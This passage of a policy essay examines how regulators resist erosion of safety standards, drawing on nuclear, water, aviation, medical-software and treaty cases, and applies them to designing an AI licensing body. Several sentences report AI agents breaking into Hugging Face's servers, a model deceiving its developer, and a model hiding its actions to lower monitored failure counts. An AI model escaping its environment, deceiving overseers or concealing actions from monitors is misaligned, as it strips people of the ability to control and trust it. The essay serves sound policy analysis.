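This record fits the case for separation, but the accident would have made almost any Japanese regulator stricter for some years. The NRA's decisions as memory of the accident fades are a better test. In February 2023 its commissioners voted four to one for a change that lets reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent shut down. Akira Ishiwatari, the dissenter, objected that the change was not based on any new scientific or technical knowledge. Parliament then gave the industry ministry the decision on how long reactors may operate, though the NRA still checks ageing plants at least every ten years and can refuse to let them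 continue. The government made the change openly, so it was not erosion in the strict sense, but it shows that a ministry that promotes an industry can regain control of a decision even while the regulator remains independent.

### Rules against backsliding

The US Clean Water Act makes it harder for officials to weaken a standard that they have already set. Factories and sewage works need permits that limit what they discharge, and these permits last at most five years. Since 1987 the Act has generally forbidden officials to renew a permit with a weaker limit. The main exceptions apply when:

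- the operator has substantially altered the plant;
- new information, other than revised regulations, guidance or test methods, would have justified a weaker limit in the first place;
- officials made a technical mistake or misread the law in setting certain limits;
- events beyond the operator's control make a weaker limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy;
- the operator installed and properly ran the required equipment but still could not meet the limit.

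Even then, the new limit must meet current national minimums and must not cause the water to violate its quality standard. The exception for new information lets officials loosen a limit in response to evidence, but not because of a new policy alone. This is nearly the same as the distinction between legitimate loosening and erosion.

A similar rule stopped a new administration from weakening an energy efficiency standard. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the Energy Department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration reduced the increase to 20%. Federal law forbids the department to weaken an efficiency standard after publishing it, so in 2004 an appeals court restored the stricter one.

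Environmental lawyers call the broader idea non-regression. France added it to its environmental code in 2016, and the following year its highest administrative court struck down parts of a decree that exempted some small motor-racing tracks and leisure sites from environmental review. But the principle restrains ministers more than it does parliament. In 2020 parliament let sugar-beet growers resume using neonicotinoids, bee-harming insecticides it had earlier banned, and the Constitutional Council upheld the law.

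These rules mostly protect the written criterion, which is only one of the five parts of an approval standard. In Sackett v. EPA (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. A developer who fills in any other wetland no longer needs a federal permit, so the anti-backsliding rule has no permit to protect. The rule also doesn't stop a government from dismissing the inspectors.

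### Twin-engine flights over the ocean

Aviation regulators have loosened one rule several times without raising the risk it was meant to control. From 1953, American twin-engine airliners had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine flying speed. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for. The FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Each step required a record of reliability, with a benchmark of about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180.

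If engines fail independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that the second engine fails during a T-hour diversion is about λT.

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per engine hour | Chance that the second engine also stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.00005 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 hours | 0.00002 | about 1 in 17,000 |

When the FAA loosened its distance limit from 120 to 180 minutes, it also required a lower rate of engine failure. The stricter rate makes the first failure less likely as well as the second, so on flights of equal length, the chance of losing both engines at the 180-minute limit is about a quarter of the chance at the 120-minute limit (0.4² × 1.5 = 0.24).

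This arrangement resists the normalization of deviance because regulators compare each engine type with a number fixed in advance, and shutdowns are common enough to count. A hundred twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, accumulate 800,000 engine hours annually. They would have 16 shutdowns a year at the stricter rate and 40 at the looser one. A regulator could tell those rates apart within a year, whereas 24 safe shuttle flights provided very little evidence about the shuttle's failure rate.

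The FAA can also reduce the diversion time it allows. By 2014 it had approved diversions of up to 330 minutes for the Boeing 787. In April 2018, after compressor blades cracked in some of the 787's Rolls-Royce engines, the agency cut the limit to 140 minutes for aircraft with those engines.

The method has two weak points. One is the assumption that engines fail independently. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus lost both engines over the Atlantic because a badly fitted part had caused a fuel leak, and it glided to the Azores with 306 people on board. Airlines on such routes now avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines. The other is that manufacturers want approval before their aircraft have a service record. The Boeing 777 received its 180-minute approval in 1995, before it carried passengers, based on extensive tests. It performed well, but the 787 also already had long-range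 approval when the FAA grounded it in January 2013 because its batteries had overheated, a problem that a count of engine shutdowns could not have predicted.

### Medical software that changes after approval

American regulators use a different method for medical software. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its application. The plan describes each change, the tests it must pass and the results that count as success. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but any other change needs a new review.

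Suppose a program finds 92% of tumours in a set of scans, and its plan allows retraining if the new version finds at least 90%. The tenth version must still reach 90%. This fixed minimum prevents the gradual decline that can occur when the FDA compares each device only with its predecessor. Congress also requires a rival that seeks approval by equivalence to compare its device with the version the FDA examined, not with one that the original manufacturer changed later.

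The company still runs the tests and could retrain the model many times, then submit only the version that scored best by luck, so the plan needs fresh test data as well as a fixed pass mark. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates the accountability of the FDA's system for AI devices as strong because the agency can demand information and order recalls. That is one analyst's judgement. Most of the more than 1,250 devices authorised by early 2025 were also narrow programs, three-quarters of them in radiology. None used generative AI, whose range of outputs is much harder to test against a list written in advance.

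### Accident investigators and foreign regulators

An agency that investigates accidents involving technology it approved may have to criticise its own decision. Congress therefore made the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The board doesn't approve aircraft, so it has no earlier decision to defend. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the department must respond within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it.

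The National Transportation Safety Board can't force the FAA to act. In July 1996, vapour in a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 off New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December, the board recommended keeping flammable vapour out of airliners' fuel tanks, but the FAA did not require this until July 2008, largely because of the cost. Publicity made the delay embarrassing but did not end it. Investigators also usually begin work after the harm has occurred, and they can lose their independence. President Trump dismissed one of the board's members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

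A foreign regulator can act sooner, and it has power over the product. Countries usually accept much of one another's work on aircraft safety, but they can stop. After the 737 MAX crashes, Europe insisted on its own review of the aircraft. The FAA also rates other countries' aviation authorities. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's, which barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and strengthened its oversight, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

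Mexico had a strong reason to comply because its airlines needed American passengers. A small country would have much less effect if it stopped recognizing American approvals. Larger countries can also punish a foreign examiner for being careful. In January 2026 Trump threatened to withdraw American approval from Canadian-made aircraft because Canada had not yet certified several Gulfstream business jets. Outsiders often can't tell whether a delay in certification is due to caution or protectionism.

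### Unions in Norway's oil industry

In Norway's offshore oil industry, unions take part in regulation alongside employers and the government. Two chapters of Le Coze and Journé's *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* describe how this works. The three parties discuss draft rules in one standing forum and safety problems in another, and use a shared yearly risk survey. On each site, a safety representative can legally halt work that puts anyone in immediate danger, without having to pay for the lost production.

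This design works against both capture and the normalization of deviance because workers know what happens on the platform and suffer first if the company is wrong. The system had its hardest test around 2000, after intensive cost-cutting. Companies claimed safety had never been better, while unions said it had declined. The regulator sided strongly with the unions, and its director described a culture in which "breaches of regulations and procedures have been incorporated as normal practice and accepted." The three parties then set up the safety forum and revived their cooperation. In a later dispute over a new well design, they discussed the plan together and unanimously rejected it.

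The evidence for the system is mostly interviews and documents, which can't establish how many accidents the unions prevented. Cooperation also has a drawback. The regulator prefers dialogue to penalties, and one safety representative described how a company tidied up before the regulator's visits. After unions complained about a rise in incidents, Norway's auditor general investigated and concluded that the regulator was too reluctant to use its stronger sanctions, but did not recommend abandoning dialogue.

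Le Coze and Journé's contributors warn that other countries can't simply copy the model, because it depends on strong unions and high trust. Unions represent workers, whose interests can differ from the public's. A union may fight hard for escape routes on a platform but resist closing a dangerous plant that employs its members. Public-interest groups can represent the public if they have a formal seat, access to the evidence and enough money to hire experts. Without those, they can do little more than comment on what the company chooses to show them.

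### Protecting people who report problems

All these outsiders depend partly on insiders. In January 2026 the Japanese power company Chubu Electric admitted that it might have hand-picked earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka nuclear plant. The NRA, which had received a tip-off the year before, suspended its review. An examiner who read only the application would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

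Laws against retaliation help people report wrongdoing, but paying whistleblowers may help more. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. The comparison only suggests that payment makes people more willing to come forward, because health care also differs from other industries in other ways, and the study covered fraud rather than safety.

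Another approach is to collect reports of problems without waiting for someone to break the law or get hurt. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report close calls confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. Pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it does not license them. The reports give regulators warning signs they would otherwise miss, though someone still has to compare them with the original standard.

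### The cost of a bar that is hard to lower

A rule that is hard to weaken under pressure is also hard to change when good evidence counts against it. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The clause left examiners no discretion for outside interests to exploit. But as chemists learned to detect traces thousands of times smaller, the same wording came to forbid much smaller risks, a form of policy drift towards strictness. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

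How rigid a standard should be depends on which changes the rigidity blocks. Suppose that, of 100 proposals to loosen a standard, 40 have good evidence behind them and 60 don't. An anti-backsliding rule that stops half of the good proposals and nine-tenths of the bad ones blocks 20 useful corrections and 54 harmful changes. It does more good than harm unless blocking a useful correction does more than 2.7 times (54/20) as much harm as allowing a harmful change. A rule to prevent accidents that could kill thousands would easily meet this condition, but a rule for food labels might not.

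Legislators can also keep a rule correctable by giving it an expiry date, scheduling reviews or requiring public reasons for any change. The main difference is that a rule with an expiry date lapses if nobody renews it, whereas under the other two measures it stays in force until someone changes it.

| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date on the rule | The rule disappears | Delay is enough to remove protection |
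| Expiry date on an exemption | The stricter rule returns | Officials may keep extending the exemption |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays | Reviews are often late |
| Public reasons for loosening | The rule stays | Quiet leniency escapes the duty |

An expiry date on the rule itself is the most dangerous of these, because the rule can lapse without a vote to end it. A US programme that required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to guard against terrorists needed regular renewal by Congress. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote, so the programme lapsed and federal inspectors lost their authority.

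Putting an expiry date on exemptions helps keep a standard from slipping. EU law restricts lead and other toxic substances in electronics but grants exemptions, most of them for up to five years. A company that wants to keep one must apply again and show that it still has no good substitute, so the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the looser rule. However, the exemption remains valid until the European Commission decides on its renewal, so a slow decision benefits the applicant.

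Scheduled reviews can either tighten or loosen a standard. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency loosened its limit on ozone in 1979 and has tightened it three times since 1997. It often misses the deadline, sometimes until it is sued. A late review does less damage than a late renewal, because the old limit stays in force.

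Requiring agencies to give public reasons costs less than the other safeguards and is the easiest to combine with them. The Reagan administration lost its first attempt to scrap the airbag rule because of this requirement. In 2009, however, the Supreme Court held that an agency does not have to prove a new policy better than the old one. It must acknowledge the change and give good reasons, with a fuller explanation if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact. A stricter duty for safety rules could require the agency to state how much additional risk it is accepting and what evidence it relies on. Even that would apply only to decisions an agency announces. American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a rule, so an official can avoid giving reasons by leaving the rule unchanged and sending fewer inspectors.

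## How could an AI licensing body be built to hold its standard?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. None of these laws creates a licensing regime, because developers do not need approval to train or release a model. But the laws contain some of the parts a licensing body would need, and their short history shows which parts legislators give up most quickly.

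### What the three state laws fix

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
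| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing that identifies the company and its owners | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. For example, the developer must describe how it decides whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law leaves the developer to decide how much danger is too much and which safeguards are enough.

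A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in this group. It can reduce that risk by promising less. In California and Illinois, it may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer could legally delete a promise to pause, as Anthropic did from its own policy in February 2026, if it explained why.

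The California and Illinois laws close the loophole that lets Meta lower its standard when a rival releases an equally dangerous model. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can find from other sources, but another company's general-purpose model does not count as another source.

Both states define a reportable incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 injured nobody. A developer would have to report a similar escape only if it caused a catastrophe or if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of one. The state may therefore receive few reports of near misses, which it would need to detect the normalization of deviance.

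All three laws also depend on a fixed computing threshold, which will become less effective as algorithms improve. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but says the law's value depends on the state keeping the definition up to date.

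### Audits that legislators dropped

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

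Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. This is part of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires, but it doesn't show that lobbying caused the changes. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and legislators may have weakened this one to avoid another veto.

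In December 2025, New York's governor signed a version of the RAISE Act that required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, she signed an amendment that brought the law closer to California's and removed the audit requirement before any company had to comply with it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that matching California could make it easier for developers to comply in several states. This is the California effect in reverse, because the larger state's weaker law became the model. New York did keep some stricter terms. A new state office can issue regulations, including further reporting duties, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

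Illinois then went further than either state. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a lenient auditor can expect to be hired again. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The developer may also redact the report before the state receives it.

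All three states let companies comply with some duties by following an equivalent federal rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, only Illinois requires that rule to include independent audits. This prevents one kind of erosion, in which companies avoid the audit by following a federal rule that doesn't require one.

### The Carnegie report

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting such laws into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. It treats the early choices as the most important, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

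Checking is the weaker half of this arrangement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report itself says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

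*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) describes California as one of many governments that want compulsory AI audits, with lawmakers still learning about the pitfalls.

An AI licensing body would have to recruit from a small group of experts, most of whom have ties to the companies. The Carnegie report drew on the same group. By the time it came out, one of its 18 named writers and advisers had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that these moves affected their work.

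### A single public agency

The simplest way to turn these laws into a licensing regime would be to let one public agency refuse developers permission to operate a frontier model. Illinois already forbids large developers to operate one without a current filing, so legislators could require the agency's approval instead.

A single agency would see every application and could judge each by the same written criterion, which would help prevent normalization. It could also demand full access to every model. But companies would have only one body to win over, and if the agency were federal, a president could dismiss its heads. A national agency also couldn't remove competition from abroad.

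The Institute for Security and Technology finds a serious gap in OpenAI's proposed federal framework. A government evaluator would test each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If five developers each submitted four models a year and a team of examiners needed three months per model, the agency would need five teams. With only three, it could examine 12 of the 20 models, and the other eight would be released unexamined.

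If a missed deadline instead meant the developer had to wait, the same shortage would delay eight launches. Developers would then have a reason to lobby for more examiners, as drug companies did in 1992 when they agreed to pay fees for faster reviews. Developers would also lobby for quicker tests, so the rule helps only if the approval criterion is hard to change.

### Private certifiers

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose regulatory markets. As Mehta summarises the scheme, the government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators that compete to oversee developers, and audit those regulators. Dean Ball proposes voluntary oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that accept oversight and meet a heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

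Both schemes suit a field in which nobody knows the right tests yet, because several certifiers can try different ones. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. Ball would therefore have certifiers oversee whole companies, which is a good way to address policy drift. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

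Developers who can choose their certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, the same weakness found among garages and credit-rating agencies. Suppose legal protection is worth $20 million a year to a developer, and meeting one certifier's demands would cost $15 million while meeting another's would cost $5 million. If both certificates give the same protection, the developer gains $5 million from the strict certifier and $15 million from the lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to lower their standards, but the government can identify a lenient certifier only by rechecking some of its work. That requires expert staff, and the shortage of such staff is a main argument for using private certifiers.

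Legal protection is also a weak incentive against the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion in court, even if its model causes $1 trillion in damage. A developer that ignores such a risk, or expects few lawsuits, may not opt in. Regulatory markets avoid this problem if the law requires every developer to submit to a private regulator.

### A separate technical institute

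Another proposal separates measurement from licensing decisions. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study risks but did not regulate the development of advanced models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes adding a flexible regulator that works from broad principles.

Like America's air accident investigators, an institute that does not issue licences has no past approvals to defend. It could publish its measurements even when the regulator disagreed with them, so a minister who wanted a lenient decision would have to overrule a public finding. This helps guard against capture and normalization. But a regulator that applies broad principles relies more on judgement than on a written limit, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if it became more lenient.

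Politicians can still change the purpose of an institute that is separate from the regulator. Mehta notes that in 2025 the American government redirected its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, towards standards and innovation. The center also has no mandate to make companies report incidents. Once an institute's findings can stop a release, companies have less reason to give it voluntary access to their models, so it would need a legal right to examine them.

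### An international body that licenses exceptions

A ban on superintelligence needs an authority to decide which systems it doesn't cover. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the three state laws. It would permit runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. Inspectors would verify both limits by tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for. An international technical body could approve exceptions in fields it considered safe, such as medical technology.

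The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked similarly since 1997. Each member may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and international inspectors visit the declared facilities. The limit is easier to check than a model's distance from superintelligence, because inspectors can weigh the chemicals. But inspections can miss what a country hides. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its government had used sarin in 2017.

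The rules for amending a treaty matter as much as the limit it sets. One country can defeat a formal amendment to the chemical weapons treaty by voting against it, which makes the treaty hard to weaken. But a limit on computing must keep falling as algorithms improve, and under the same rule one country could block every reduction.

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule for this purpose. Two-thirds of its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds them all. An AI treaty could let a similar majority lower the limit but require unanimity to raise it.

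The Montreal Protocol shows that exemptions can shrink. Countries that wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, had to apply repeatedly and show that farmers had no feasible alternative. The amount approved for the United States fell from about 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 in 2016, the last year of the exemption. Exemptions for AI may be harder to shrink. Farmers were looking for substitutes for methyl bromide, which did not become more powerful each year, whereas an exempted AI system would probably improve, and its owner would want to extend the exemption.

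### Applying for a licence

Suppose the company with the drug-discovery model applies to a national licensing body assembled from designs that have worked elsewhere. The company must register each safety test before running it and later report every result. The FDA similarly learns of drug trials in advance. The rule is harder to enforce for AI because a drug trial involves hundreds of patients and doctors, while an engineer can run a secret test in an afternoon and delete the result. The body would therefore depend on employees to report hidden tests, and the law should protect those who do, including contractors, whom California's law does not cover.

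The licensing body then chooses the evaluator at random and pays it a flat fee from a fund that all developers pay into, as in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, so the fund has a precedent. A second team repeats a fifth of the tests.

Randomly assigning auditors worked in Gujarat partly because there were many of them. If only eight organisations can test a frontier model and six are excluded because they have worked for the applicant, the applicant can court the remaining two. Even a non-profit evaluator may need the company's help. Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for with credits.

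Developers could easily fund the evaluations. Twenty a year with the same amount of processing would cost $8 million, or $9.6 million with the rechecks. Five developers with the minimum revenue of $500 million each could cover that with 0.4% of it. Salaries would add to the cost, but qualified people are much harder to find than money. Since there are only about five leading developers to examine, a public institute could use its own staff for the main evaluations and save the few independent evaluators for the random rechecks.

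### Publishing and appealing the decision

The licensing body should publish its criterion, the evaluator's report and its reasons for every approval or refusal. That would go further than the FDA, which releases its reviews only for drugs it approves. Officials, not the company, should decide what to redact. Some secrecy is necessary because a developer could train its next model to pass a published test, and a detailed report on a dangerous ability could help a criminal. The body could publish the scores, and release the tests once it has replaced them.

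A refused company would normally be able to appeal to a court, but if nobody can appeal an approval, courts will correct only wrong refusals. Suppose the body wrongly refuses ten applications and wrongly approves ten, and courts reverse half of the wrong refusals. Five wrong refusals and all ten wrong approvals would remain, and examiners would learn that they get into trouble only for being too strict.

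American water law lets citizens sue a factory that breaks its permit, and a neighbour can gather evidence by sampling the river. Outsiders can't examine a model that a company keeps on its own servers, so the right to appeal an approval might belong instead to the technical institute and to a public advocate with access to the full file. Rival companies should not have this right, because they could use appeals to delay a competitor's launch.

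### Ending and renewing a licence

The licence lasts one year, and the company must apply again to keep it. This borrows from the expiring exemptions for toxic substances in European electronics, but drops the flawed rule that keeps an exemption in force while officials decide whether to renew it. If the company applies too late or its evidence is inadequate, it must stop taking new customers. Hospitals that already use the model could keep it for a limited period, since a sudden shutdown might harm patients. Once a model's weights are released, an expiring licence cannot undo the release, so the body would have to demand stronger evidence before allowing it.

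Between renewals, the company may update the model under a plan approved in advance, as makers of medical software can. The plan sets a minimum score for each safety test and lists the abilities an update must not add. Such a plan is harder to write for a general model than for software that reads scans, because retraining can add abilities that nobody thought to list.

Certain events would suspend the licence automatically. This rule is based on the count of engine shutdowns that governs twin-engine flights over oceans. The law might suspend a licence if the AI model acts outside its permitted environment more than once in a million tasks. If the company monitors three million tasks and sees no such event, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. This method works for small failures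 that monitors can recognise, but it can't establish that a catastrophe is unlikely. A model that hides its actions would also lower the count.

### Lowering the criterion

Officials who grant licences should not be able to loosen the licensing criterion, because a difficult application would tempt them to loosen it so that the applicant could pass. To loosen it, the body would have to state how much extra risk it was accepting, cite new evidence, get a published opinion from the technical institute and wait for the legislature to vote. This procedure combines the anti-backsliding rule for American water permits with a duty to give public reasons.

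A water permit's pollution limit means the same thing every year, but AI tests go out of date, so the licensing body must keep replacing them. Each replacement could lower the standard without anyone noticing. One remedy is to keep a fixed set of older models and run both the old and new tests on them. If six of ten models fail the old test and only four fail the new one, the standard has dropped unless the body can show that the old test was wrong to fail the other two.

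A measure of risk can also loosen without anyone changing it. Mehta proposes scoring a model's potential for harm as C × A × R, where C is the computing used to train it, A its autonomy and R its reach. Higher scores would trigger stronger safeguards, and faster progress across the industry would tighten them further. But autonomy and reach are measured relative to the leading systems of the day. If a model scores 1 for autonomy and a rival then releases one twice as autonomous, the first model's autonomy score falls to 0.5, which halves its overall score even though it is as dangerous as before. A licensing body should measure autonomy against a fixed reference, or the formula itself will cause normalization of deviance.

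### The case against building such a body

Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and be vulnerable to political pressure. He adds that nobody is likely to achieve complete control over AI development, and that giving anyone such control may be undesirable. A body that can refuse any powerful model could also favour the government's friends.

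The Carnegie report warns that rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence before legislators choose stricter rules. Anti-backsliding rules would protect a bad criterion as well as a good one, and the first criterion for AI will probably be partly wrong. This is a strong argument for making tests easy to replace, but a weaker one for having no licence, because the company frameworks that would otherwise govern releases rely on the same immature tests.

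The most serious objection to licensing is that a weak licence could do more harm than none. Customers, courts and other governments may treat an approved model as safe and drop their own precautions. If licensing stops 30% of the harm from dangerous models, total harm still rises if false confidence multiplies the remaining harm by more than about 1.43. If an examiner stopped 80% of the harm, total harm would rise only if false confidence multiplied the remainder by more than five.

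A legislature could reduce this danger by keeping developers legally liable after approval and letting states set stricter rules. Both measures would lose it the industry's support, because protection from lawsuits and a single national rule are among the main things a licensing law can offer companies in return for accepting an examiner who can refuse them a license.
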